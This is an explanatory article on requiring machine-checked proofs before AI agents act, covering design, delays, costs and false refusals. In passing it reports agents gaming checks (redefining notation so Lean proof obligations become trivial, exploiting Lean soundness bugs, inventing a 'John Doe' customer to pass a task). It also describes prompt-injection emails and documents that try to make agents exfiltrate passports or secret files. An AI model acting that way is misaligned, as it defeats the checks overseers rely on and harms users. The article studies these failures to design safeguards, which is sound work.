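# How delay, cost and competition weaken proof requirements on AI agent actions

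## What does it mean to require a proof before an AI agent acts?

A proof gate is a program that lets an AI agent act only if a mathematical proof about the action passes an automatic check. AI agents, which today are mostly language models with extra software around them, use tools to send messages, make payments, change files and book services for a person or a company. Some safety researchers would require a proof gate for all such actions, or at least for those that could do serious damage. A proof covers every outcome that a formal description of the situation allows, while testing covers only the cases that somebody tried.

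Finding proofs takes time and computing power, though, and experts have to write down in a formal language what "safe" means. Some harmless actions are delayed or never happen. An operator who faces these problems every day has a reason to require fewer proofs, whether by raising the threshold, reclassifying actions as low-stakes or granting exemptions. How strong that pressure is depends on exactly what the operator has promised to require, and people use "proof" for quite different arrangements.

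### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and described it as having three parts. The world model formally describes how an action can affect its surroundings. The specification states precisely what must remain true for an action to count as safe. The verifier establishes that the AI system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification according to the world model. In one of their examples, on DNA synthesis, the world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, the specification excludes sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the system must verify that the risk of each sequence stays below a conservative bound.

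A verifier does not have to produce a proof in the strict sense. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, up to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. A rule that an agent must have a proof before it acts requires a verifier at level 9 or 10.

Many of these designs leave the agent unverified. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the insides of language models as far too messy for easy formal verification. But such a model can still provide a proof that the action it recommends is safe, and the proof's validity does not depend on the model's motives. The idea goes back at least to the late 1990s, when the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code. A program arrives with a proof of its safety,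 and the recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

The proposals differ in how much they would require proofs for. Tegmark and Omohundro want to start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then add the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Other designs require a proof every time an agent uses a tool. A cost-conscious operator would probably choose something in between and require proofs only for actions that its own rules define as high-stakes. This saves a great deal of work, but somebody has to decide which actions count as high-stakes and can later change that decision.

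### One booking, step by step

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents the most detailed recent design, which puts every tool call through a proof gate. In its running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every instant: the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, it may disclose the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also contains the proof gate, the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency's fee.

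The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock now forms the proof obligation, the exact statement that the agent must prove before this one action may run. It works this statement out itself from the contract, from the model of the booking tool and from what the agent can see. Write *v* for what the agent sees, *C* for the clauses, *i* for the details of the request and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) for "the tool, given *i* in state *s*, can pass through state *s′*". The obligation is then:

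For every active state *s* where View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) holds, at least one *s′* satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*), and every such *s′* satisfies *C*(*s′*).

In words, the clauses hold during and after the call, whatever the booking service answers and whatever the agent cannot see. At least one *s′* must exist because, if the model did not cover the request, it would list no outcomes, and "every outcome is safe" would be trivially true.

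Nobody has rated the Belvedere, so the statement is false and no valid proof of it exists. The Airlock rejects the booking and returns the reason. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and requests a night at 900 euros. It must now prove that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, that 8 ≥ 7, and that the booking involves no new disclosure of the passport. The agent attaches a short proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. The checker accepts it, the booking runs, and the record shows 900 euros committed. If the agent had next requested a room at 1,200 euros, the total would have been 2,100, which is over the 2,000 limit, so no valid proof would have existed.

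Later, an email instructs the agent to send the passport to an address that is not the consulate's. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks it, again because the statement is false. The Airlock does not detect the commission or identify the email as an attack, and does not need to do either.

While the agent looks for a proof, prices change and messages arrive, so a proof about the state of a minute ago may no longer apply. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require each request to specify an allowance, the number of rounds of the Airlock's own upkeep that may pass before the action starts. The proof must hold for every state that those rounds could produce. A larger allowance gives the agent more time to search but requires it to prove a stronger statement. If the allowance runs out, the request lapses even if the proof was correct.

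### Proofs, verified rules and approvals

Requiring a proof before each action is different from having experts verify a set of rules once, which a computer then applies quickly. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes the second approach. It treats the AI inside PocketFlow, a small software framework for building agents, as a source that might request any action of the permitted types. It then proves, once, that the framework never lets through an effect that violates the policy, whatever the AI requests. Nobody searches for a proof while the agent is running. The guarantee covers every sequence of actions, provided that all effects on the outside world pass through the verified layer. It does not cover content, such as whether a message is truthful.

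For many rule systems, nobody has proved that the rules achieve the safety goal. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that such a system guarantees only that the rules apply.

Verified rules move the hard work to before the agent acts, but they refuse more actions than per-action proofs do. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros protects the 2,000 euro budget, since three nights then cost at most 1,800. But it also blocks a trip with one night at 900 and two at 500, which costs 1,900 and is acceptable. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this. Relative to a given world model and a given view, any safe rule admits only actions whose proof obligation is true. Where no algorithm can decide all the obligations, any such rule that a computer can evaluate must refuse some action that a proof could have justified. An operator who replaces per-action proofs with verified rules can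 therefore gain speed without giving up safety, but loses some permitted actions.

Approval by a person or a classifier (a model trained to flag bad actions) guarantees only that one of them checked the action and accepted it. Only experiments can show how well this works against an attacker, and the results may change with the attacker. A person who must approve every action also loses much of the benefit of delegating the task, but an attentive person can notice that a trip makes no sense even when no clause forbids it.

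These arrangements can also be combined. In the travel contract, an AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the agent's proof takes the recorded rating as given. The gate therefore guarantees that the Airlock recorded an 8, but not that the hotel is good. The word "proof" also has more than one meaning. Wang's *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), as Ciliberto and colleagues describe it, uses it for structured evidence such as approval receipts rather than a mathematical derivation.

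### Searching for a proof and checking one

Checking a finished proof is routine because a program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, so people can rely on a proof that they could never read. Finding a proof is hard because the searcher has to choose which facts to use and which intermediate results to establish first, and most choices lead nowhere. Proof gates leave this search to the agent, which may use any tool or model, and keep the part that people must trust small.

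Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain the logical side of the difference. The claim that a statement has a proof can be confirmed with one example, the proof itself. The claim that it has none concerns infinitely many candidates, so even a thousand failed attempts do not show whether a proof exists. They show that when no algorithm can decide which statements in a class have proofs, any search program that always stops eventually will miss proofs for infinitely many statements that have them. A better AI model finds more proofs within a given budget, but it does not remove this limit. The limit does not apply when someone knows in advance how long the search must run, as with the small sums in the travel example. It matters once obligations involve hidden information, other people's behaviour or long chains of consequences.

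It is hard for an operator to tell why the gate refused an action. The action may have been dangerous, or the refusal may be a false one, meaning that the gate blocked a safe action because it received no acceptable proof. False refusals happen when the proof search runs out of time, or when a cautious world model includes outcomes that would never occur, which makes the proof obligation false even though the action would have done no harm. Repeated false refusals give people a respectable, and sometimes correct, argument for relaxing the gate.

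### What an accepted proof still assumes

The proof itself cannot show that the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Kang and Kim, citing Lean's release notes, report that version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness problems that AI-driven testing had found. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two separate ways. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a gate with that flaw could have accepted a "proof" for any action. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk from a flaw in any one of them. A cruder attack leaves the checker intact and changes the statement to be proved. If the agent can redefine the notation in which the obligation is written, it can make the obligation trivial to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents did this to a Lean submission system, which is why the Airlock forms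 the statement itself.

The world model must also match the world. The family's real spending stays under 2,000 euros only if the payment provider never charges more than the authorised limit; if the provider allows small overruns, the model has to include them. And the agent must have no way to act except through the gate that checks its proofs. If it has its own copy of the payment credentials, it can make payments without a proof.

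A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so.

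The specification may be wrong too. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract for booking a family's trip that requires a flight and a hotel but mistakenly omits the requirement that their dates match. Every proof is valid, but the family cannot use the trip. An operator who trims the specification under pressure gets a similar result on purpose, because the gate still checks proofs but the accepted ones guarantee less.

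### The state of the evidence

No large deployment seems to require a proof for each action. Ciliberto and colleagues provide code and theorems checked in Lean but leave practical evaluation to later work. Moon and Varshney verified a working framework, but without proofs for individual actions. So nobody has observed a proof requirement under years of deadlines and competition. The prediction that operators will gradually weaken it is based on analogies with permission prompts in coding agents, alarms in hospitals and industrial plants, and safety rules in aviation and spaceflight.

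These analogues share the friction of a proof gate, meaning the delay, expense, lost tasks and human effort that a safeguard adds. However, a nurse or programmer who sees too many warnings stops reading them, while a proof checker checks every proof in the same way, however many it has processed. The analogues are therefore better evidence about the people who decide what goes through the gate than about the gate itself.

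Dalrymple and colleagues, who support proof requirements, acknowledge that any costly safety measure invites people to disregard it, and they call the burden a "safety tax". They answer that much of the cost comes only once, because each new system should cost little to verify after researchers have good specifications and scalable verification methods. That may hold for specifications and for reusable lemmas about, say, a payment tool, but it is less obviously true of a gate that needs a new proof for every action in a changing situation. Ciliberto and colleagues say a fair trial would have to measure search and checking times, requests that expire before the gate can authorise them, and the total cost of useful work compared with other safeguards on the same tasks. They add that the results must show rejected calls alongside violations, since a gate that refuses everything would otherwise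 get a perfect score.

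## How long does a proof take and what does it cost?

Nobody seems to have published timings of a proof gate in daily use, so estimates have to rely on measurements of related systems, such as solvers that verify software, AI models that write proofs and policy checkers that screen the actions of AI agents. These measurements suggest that most steps would be fast and that a small share of slow searches would account for most of the waiting.

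### Where the time goes

Before the agent can prove anything, the gate has to form the proof obligation. Filling a fixed template with the details of a request is quick. But the gate also needs an up-to-date reading of the situation, and Ciliberto and colleagues note that this may involve queries to outside services. The agent then searches for a proof and the checker checks it. After a refusal, the agent has to repair the proof or choose another action, and the cycle starts again. The delay for one action is therefore the sum, over all attempts, of

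F + S + C + R

where F is the time to form the obligation, S the time to search, C the time to check, and R the time the agent spends after a refusal working out what to try next. If the gate accepts the first proof, there is one attempt and R is zero.

These delays mostly add up over a task, because the agent cannot do much of the work early. In the Airlock, every proof must start from a reading taken after the agent's most recent action. An agent that is still waiting for its first booking can prepare general facts about the booking tool, but it cannot finish the proof for the second booking. The Airlock also handles only one request at a time. If the agent submits a new request while the checker is working on an earlier one, the new request replaces the earlier one, and the agent loses the earlier result.

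### Why some searches run until the time limit

Many verification tools use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to search for a proof. This is a program that works out whether a formula about numbers, lists and similar data can be true. To prove that a payment stays within a budget, the solver looks for a way the payment could exceed it. If the solver rules out every such way, it has proved that the payment stays within the budget. It may instead find a case that breaks the budget, stop and return "unknown", or run until it reaches its time limit.

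How long a proof takes depends heavily on the kind of reasoning. Ke, Wu and Li (2026) explain in *SCHWARZ* that solvers have efficient methods for sums and comparisons of ordinary numbers, and that whole numbers are harder, especially when the formula multiplies unknown quantities. Exact computer arithmetic, in which numbers have a fixed size and can overflow, often requires the solver to reason bit by bit, which can be very slow for multiplication and division.

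One of their examples is a C program with a loop that computes a cube. The final statement is true, and the solver already has the algebraic fact it needs. But all the solvers they tried timed out, because they also had to work out how C converts a small integer before multiplying it by six. Their AI agent then added one intermediate fact, that the computer's result agrees with ordinary arithmetic and nothing overflows, and the proof succeeded. So a solver may time out on a true statement only because one intermediate fact is missing.

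Statements that begin "for every" cause a different problem. Suppose a rule says that every booked hotel must have a rating of at least 7. The solver has to decide which hotels to apply the rule to, and in larger problems each application can produce new objects that further rules apply to. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) reports that the solver returns "unknown" if it applies the rules too few times and runs out of time if it applies them too many times. Verification tools therefore limit how deep the chain of applications may go.

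That limit can be unpredictable. *A Deeper Look at Depth* shows that the way some leading solvers count depth can diverge, so that a small change to the input turns a successful proof into an "unknown" result. Correcting the count removed 94 percent of this instability on an especially unstable set of test problems. But it reduced timeouts by only 2 percent, so most of the long waits would remain.

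Even rewording a statement without changing its meaning can make a proof fail. *Sundance* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose proof stops working after they rename a variable, and notes that existing remedies only partly solve the problem. The effect is often modest. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), reordering groups of constraints changed the solver's running time by more than 25 percent. A slowdown of that size matters little for a proof that normally takes two seconds, but it would push a proof that normally finishes just before the time limit past it.

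Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured solver instability on a large collection of queries from three areas of software. They found significant instability in all three, and more of it in queries that take longer on average. This is a problem for a proof gate, which forms a new statement for every action, with different names, amounts and records. A proof that worked yesterday, particularly a slow one, is therefore weaker evidence that today's will work than an operator might expect. Evans and colleagues also say that instability interrupts engineers' work and makes them more likely to avoid verification. Those engineers could choose whether to verify, so this shows that unpredictable delays discourage people from using proofs, but not that a company would abandon a mandatory gate.

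Better solvers can shorten many of these waits but cannot remove them all. Kang and Kim showed that when no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, any search that always stops will miss some existing proofs. An exhaustive search with no time limit would eventually find every proof, but it would run forever on some statements that have none. Ciliberto and colleagues accept this limit for their own design and add that existing proofs may be hard to find in time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of safety methods for AI agents and found no approach that was sound, complete (able to establish every true safety claim) and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning and keeping the agent useful. It rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak because each rests on only one or two studies.

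### What takes five microseconds

Rashie (2026) claims in *Type-Checked Compliance* that Lean has already solved the delay problem. The paper proposes a gate for AI agents that trade on financial markets. Compliance staff write rules in English, an AI model translates them into Lean, and the system must prove that each trade satisfies the rules before the trade goes ahead. Rashie argues that the slow work happens in advance, leaving only a fast check at the time of the trade. The main evidence is an average time of 5 microseconds from Amazon's work on Cedar.

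Developers use the language Cedar to write rules about who may access what, for example that people may edit documents they own. In *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes how it built Cedar twice, as a simple model in Lean and as a production version in the programming language Rust. AWS feeds millions of random test cases to both and compares their answers. A test case takes an average of 5 microseconds in the Lean model and 7 in the Rust version.

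During those 5 microseconds, Lean runs an ordinary program that evaluates some access rules, and does not search for or check a proof. Lean's page on Cedar describes the figure as a time "per test case". Butterley (2025), in *Mysterious quote suggests that Lean is faster than Rust*, asked other Lean users how to interpret the comparison with Rust after someone cited it as evidence that Lean is faster. Butterley's best guess was that the Rust code does much more work.

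AWS reports that checking all the proofs and compiling the models takes 185 seconds. The proofs total 5,714 lines, so the average is about 32 milliseconds per line, including compiling. This supports the view that short proofs are quick to check. The hardest proof, which shows that Cedar's validator correctly rules out a class of errors, took 18 person-days to write. People wrote it once, for a property of the whole language, so we can't use that figure to estimate the time needed for a single action. But it shows how much longer a proof can take to find than to check.

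Cedar's developers also use automatic search for some questions, such as whether one set of rules implies another. According to a slide deck titled *Lean*, an SMT solver answers these questions, and users have to trust both the solver and the program that translates them for the solver.

Rashie's argument about doing the slow work in advance has another gap. If an agent wants to buy 50,000 Apple shares, nobody can have proved beforehand that the order is acceptable, because the order, the available capital and the state of the market were not yet known. If the rule is a simple comparison, such as "the value of the trade must not exceed the limit", a computer can evaluate it and produce the proof almost immediately. Rashie's claim of a delay below a millisecond is plausible for such rules, which probably include many financial limits. If the rule depends on hidden information or on how other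 traders may respond, a person or program has to find a proof while the agent waits.

The Lean project is more cautious about larger programs. Slides from Lean (2026) report that generating proof obligations from code inside proof assistants (programs for writing and checking formal proofs) "has not scaled so far". The slides are about verifying software, where one program can produce many obligations, so a gate that handles one small request at a time may do better. They also show that Lean's newer automation includes a technique for choosing where to apply general rules, a choice that causes a lot of trouble in SMT solvers.

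### Delays measured in AI agents

The closest measurements from working AI agents come from policy checks, which evaluate fixed rules and do not search for proofs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, a checker that examines an agent's actions before they run (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Its rules are written in Datalog, a language restricted enough that evaluating a rule always finishes.

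In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a document and email the summary. Some documents contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an attacker. Without FORGE, a scenario averaged 5.3 seconds, and the attack succeeded in all five trials. With FORGE, it averaged 7.6 to 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy, and no attack succeeded. Five trials per policy are too few to estimate the delay precisely.

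The rule check can account for very little of the extra 2.3 to 5.8 seconds. In a separate test on airline customer service, with 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. After FORGE blocks an action, the language model has to read the refusal, think again and make another request. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the larger delays to this process, which is R in the formula above.

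Another of their experiments suggests how large R can be. A team of AI agents answered questions about drug safety, and FORGE made them obtain approval before they consulted a government database. The average run took 59.4 seconds and cost 5.9 cents without FORGE, compared with 67.3 seconds and 7.1 cents with it. FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 runs. If the blocks caused all the extra time and cost, each one added about 3 seconds and less than half a cent. These agents received a clear explanation of what was missing and could fix it with one extra step. An agent whose proof search has timed out gets no such explanation, so it may need longer to recover.

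FORGE also produced uneven delays. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing attacks on agents, one policy raised the median running time by about 6 percent but the mean by about 30 percent, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. This suggests that most runs hardly slowed down while a minority slowed down a lot. The gap would probably be wider with proof searches, which, unlike FORGE's rule checks, may not finish.

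### What AI provers need

AI models now find many proofs that once required specialists, which is the best reason to expect the delays to shrink. In Ke and colleagues' system, SCHWARZ, a language model proposes proof steps and SMT solvers check them. They tested it with GPT-5.5 on 1,000 C programs, averaging 1,427 lines, where the task was to determine whether each program could reach a particular error. SCHWARZ settled 91.5 percent of them, compared with 60.1 percent for CPAchecker, a leading traditional tool, and no wrong answers passed the checks.

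The system had up to four hours and eight processor cores per program, with no limit on calls to the language model. Only 13 of the 85 unsolved programs failed mainly because time ran out. Most failures across all the tests occurred because the system's formal description of C lacked some library functions and details of memory. A proof gate would have a similar problem if its world model did not properly cover a tool the agent tries to use, and a longer search would not fix it.

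Four hours is far longer than most agents could wait to send an email or make a payment, but most such actions should be much easier to justify than the behaviour of a program with more than a thousand lines. The 91.5 percent success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a gate would achieve. It does show that a current AI model can do this kind of reasoning. How the system presents the problem also matters a great deal. When Ke and colleagues removed the feature that lets the model add intermediate facts for the solver, the success rate on the same programs fell to 75.6 percent.

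SCHWARZ usually stops a solver after 10 to 20 seconds. Ke and colleagues found that solvers often prove an obvious step within milliseconds if the formula is compact and suits their methods. When a step takes much longer, reformulating it is usually more productive than waiting. The same approach could work for a proof gate if the agent can tell what to reformulate.

Costs are harder to establish because there seems to be no published average cost per obligation for AI provers that verify software. The nearest figures are for general reasoning problems. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write formulas for an SMT solver and revise them after seeing the result. For their smallest model, training cut the average number of solver calls per attempt from 4.10 to 2.52, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed from about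 19,000 to 12,700. Accuracy rose from 85.6 to 97.0 percent over the same training.

At an assumed price of 1 dollar per million tokens, 12,700 tokens would cost about 1.3 cents, and at 10 dollars per million, about 13 cents. A task with eight gated actions, each proved at the first attempt, would then cost between about 10 cents and 1 dollar. That is a small expense for a bank transfer but a large one for an agent that makes thousands of small changes a day. Verification problems may need many times more tokens than these puzzles, and a search that times out costs money without producing a proof.

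### Requests that expire

A proof can also arrive too late, because the Airlock's time allowance has to cover both searching for the proof and checking it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest choosing an allowance long enough for both, but the statement to be proved can become false if the allowance is longer.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 euros left and wants to buy something at the price that applies when the purchase goes through. The price is 980 euros now and can rise by at most 5 euros a minute. If the agent allows three minutes for finding a proof, it has to prove that 995 euros is within the budget, which is true. If it allows ten minutes, it has to prove that 1,030 euros is within the budget, which is false. The agent therefore has to find its proof within about four minutes or give up the purchase, even if the price never moves.

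Nobody has measured how often this would happen. Ciliberto and colleagues want an evaluation to measure expired requests and how often agents can reuse facts already proved about a tool, because reuse could turn many searches into routine arithmetic. They also want the total cost to include writing the contract, maintaining the gate and paying for outside services, which a price per proof would leave out.

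### What a few timeouts do to the average

A simple calculation shows why rare timeouts matter so much. Suppose a task includes eight gated actions. For each one, the agent finds a proof in 2 seconds with a probability of 90 percent, and otherwise searches in vain until a limit of 600 seconds. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out checking and retries. The average delay per task is

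8 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 600) = 494 seconds

or about 8.2 minutes. If timeouts are independent of each other, the probability that a task meets at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent.

| Change | Average delay per task | Tasks with at least one timeout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 minutes | 57% |
| Successful proofs take 1 second instead of 2 | 8.1 minutes | 57% |
| 5% of searches time out instead of 10% | 4.3 minutes | 34% |
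| The limit is 60 seconds instead of 600 | 1.0 minute | 57% |

Finding successful proofs twice as fast saves about 7 seconds per task, while halving the share of timeouts saves about 4 minutes. A developer who reports only how quickly the system finds a typical proof therefore leaves out the share of timeouts, which matters most to users.

The average delay of 8.2 minutes is also not close to what users would experience on any single task. About 43 percent of tasks run into no timeouts and are delayed by only 16 seconds. Another 38 percent run into exactly one and are delayed by just over 10 minutes, and the remaining 19 percent run into two or more and are delayed by at least 20 minutes. In practice, timeouts would probably cluster, because some tasks involve harder reasoning throughout. Fewer tasks would then run into timeouts, but those tasks would be delayed longer, and the average would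 stay the same.

Some searches would find a proof only after the first minute, and a 60-second limit turns those into false refusals. The example assumes that slow searches never succeed, so the table makes a shorter limit look better than it is.

The agent could instead stop a search early and try a different wording. Suppose it spends at most 20 seconds on each wording and tries up to three. If each wording has an independent 90 percent chance of success, the average delay falls to about 34 seconds per task, and fewer than 1 percent of tasks contain an action that the agent cannot prove. If hard statements stay hard however the agent words them, the delay is still only about a minute, but 57 percent of tasks contain such an action. Which case is more realistic depends on why the searches fail, and nobody has measured that for the obligations a gate would produce.

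An operator could immediately remove almost all of the delay by exempting the slow actions from the gate. In the example, the 10 percent of actions that time out cause 97 percent of the delay, and the other 90 percent would still require proofs. But proofs tend to be hardest to find when information is hidden or an action has a long chain of possible consequences, so some of the exempted actions may be the ones that most need a proof.

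## How much useful work and human labour does a proof gate cost?

Besides causing delay, a proof gate blocks some useful work, because it also refuses safe actions that nobody managed to prove safe. The agent then has to find another way to do the job, and if it can't, a person has to step in or the task fails. People also have to write the specification and the world model and keep both up to date.

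### Why most refusals would be mistakes

Suppose agents make 10,000 gated calls, of which 10 are unsafe, and the gate refuses those 10 and 3 percent of the 9,990 safe calls, or about 300. Only 10 of the roughly 310 refusals, about 3 percent, are correct.

This happens because safe actions vastly outnumber unsafe ones, so even a small error rate among them produces many refusals. If a share *u* of all calls is unsafe and the gate refuses all of those plus a share *f* of the safe ones, the share of refusals that are right is

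*u* / (*u* + *f*(1 − *u*))

| Unsafe calls per 10,000 | Safe calls refused | Total refusals | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 310 | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1,270 | 79% |

For half of its refusals to be correct, the gate could refuse only about one safe call in a thousand. The last row might describe an attack in which hidden instructions control many of the agents. About four in five of the same gate's refusals are then correct, but an operator who has seen only months without such an attack won't have experienced this.

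An engineer who investigates 20 of the 310 refusals at random has about an even chance of finding that all 20 were mistakes. The engineer could then reasonably conclude that a refusal usually means the proof search failed, and will tend to treat the next one as a technical fault, even if it is one of the ten that matter. The accidents that the gate prevents appear in the log only as a few more refusals.

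The 3 percent rate applies to each gated action, so false refusals affect a larger share of tasks. If each task includes eight gated actions and the refusals are independent, about 22 percent of tasks have at least one false refusal.

### Refusing when unsure

Nobody seems to have measured how many safe actions a proof gate refuses in practice. Four studies from 2026 measured how other kinds of enforcement affect AI agents. None tests per-action proofs, but they show how agents cope when something blocks their actions.

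Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands, which coding agents type to run other programs. The checker looks at whether a command is well formed, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. On 9,930 test commands, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms involved genuine options missing from the checker's list, which it had compiled from the programs' help pages. Gaps in a world model would cause false refusals in a similar way.

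About 97.5 percent of the checker's flags were right, compared with the 3 percent above, but four out of five test commands were invalid because Althoubi had deliberately broken valid commands to create them. If only 1 command in 100 were invalid, the checker would raise about 96 correct flags and 990 false ones per 10,000 commands, so only 9 percent of its flags would be right. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. That sample is small, but it suggests that real agents make far fewer of these errors than the test set contains.

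The checks for syntax and missing programs raised no false alarms and still caught half of the errors. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking only commands that fail these checks and issuing a warning about doubtful options. A proof gate cannot use this compromise, because it would let actions with a warning run without a proof.

Another of Althoubi's experiments more closely resembles a proof gate. Coding agents sometimes edit a file that has changed since they read it, and the edit may land in the wrong place without causing an error. A cautious method, which applied an edit only when it found a clear match, made one such mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51 percent of simple edits to changed files, while a looser method applied 98 percent and put about 2 percent in the wrong place. The cautious method thus gave up 47 edits in every 100 to avoid about 2 bad ones. Althoubi had changed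 the files on purpose, and on unchanged files the cautious method lost nothing as long as the edit quoted the code around it. So how much useful work is lost by refusing when unsure depends heavily on how often the agent's information is out of date.

### Whether the agent can find another way

A refusal does little harm if the agent can reach the same goal another way. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a separate policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. A program then checked every tool call against that policy. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the invoices first and then pay only Acme, and only the invoiced amount.

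The policies reduced useful work only slightly. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, agents running on four different models each completed between 1 and 5 fewer tasks with a policy than without one. On a sample of 20 longer tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with a policy, compared with 45 without one.

Many of the failures came from wrong guesses about the data. One policy was written for a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Another check rejected an update to a "standing order" for rent because the bank had recorded it as a one-time payment. Both actions were harmless, and a person writing the rules without seeing the records could easily have made the same mistakes.

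On the longer tasks, agents got past 84 percent of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, the policies blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agents followed only 17 of those blocks with an allowed call. Of the 20 runs with a block, 11 failed. Tiffany and colleagues explain that these blocks mostly affected actions that change something, such as editing a scheduled payment, and that the agents had no other way to carry them out. An agent that cannot open one web page can often use another, but it cannot replace the one payment that the user asked for. Most high-stakes actions are like the payment. An operator who limits the gate to them would get fewer refusals, but each refusal would be more likely to end the task.

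These runs also give a rough check on the 3 percent in the example. Most AgentDojo tasks took three or four steps, so 54 blocks in 388 runs is about 4 percent of steps. Some of those blocks probably stopped real mistakes, and a proof gate could do better or worse, but 3 percent is not unreasonably high.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that companies often place on software. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0 to 167.3 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points and had the smallest rise in cost. An operator who tracks only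 success or only cost could therefore miss most of the restrictions' effect.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where the rules closed off the usual route:

| Tasks under the strictest policy | Success without restrictions | Success with restrictions | Average cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 |
| 32 tasks that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 |

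The remaining seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited. Agents rarely gave up early. They built workarounds, such as compiling a missing tool from source code, and often ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. On one task the researchers ran 100 times in each setting, the success rate fell from 90 to 29 percent and the median cost tripled.

Davidovich and colleagues note that an operator can predict these losses by replaying known solutions under the new rules before any agent starts work. An operator could test a proof gate in a similar way, by taking tasks that people have already completed safely and trying to prove each step. This would reveal many false refusals before they disrupted anyone's work, and would identify the tasks that are most tempting to exempt.

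### Successes that a gate ought to prevent

Counting completed tasks can overstate how much useful work a gate prevents, because an agent may complete a task by breaking a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, using two fairly small open models in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and an online shop. In one setup, the model checked its own proposed actions against the company's rules and had to revise the ones it rejected.

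This checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 but hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. In the shop, the larger model completed 21.2 percent of tasks without the checks and 21.5 percent with them, but it completed only 0.0 and 0.6 percent without breaking a rule. In one conversation without the checks, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

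The checker caught up to 94 percent of the proposals that broke a rule, but the agents were bad at finding acceptable alternatives. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue, an exception that a proof gate could not make. This happened in only 28 conversations, one of which succeeded, so the exception explains little of the result. In those conversations the checker gave the same reason every time, which suggests that more attempts would not have helped.

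If a strict gate had blocked every violation in the shop and the agents had found no other way, the completion rate would have fallen from about 21 percent to almost zero. A manager who counted only completed tasks would see a large loss, although nearly all the lost "successes" had broken a rule. Operators therefore need to know how many tasks the agent completed safely before and after they introduced the gate. The models that Sah and colleagues tested struggled with these tasks even without enforcement, and the stronger models in the *Sapien* experiments recovered from many more blocks, at least on long tasks.

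### Writing the specification and keeping it current

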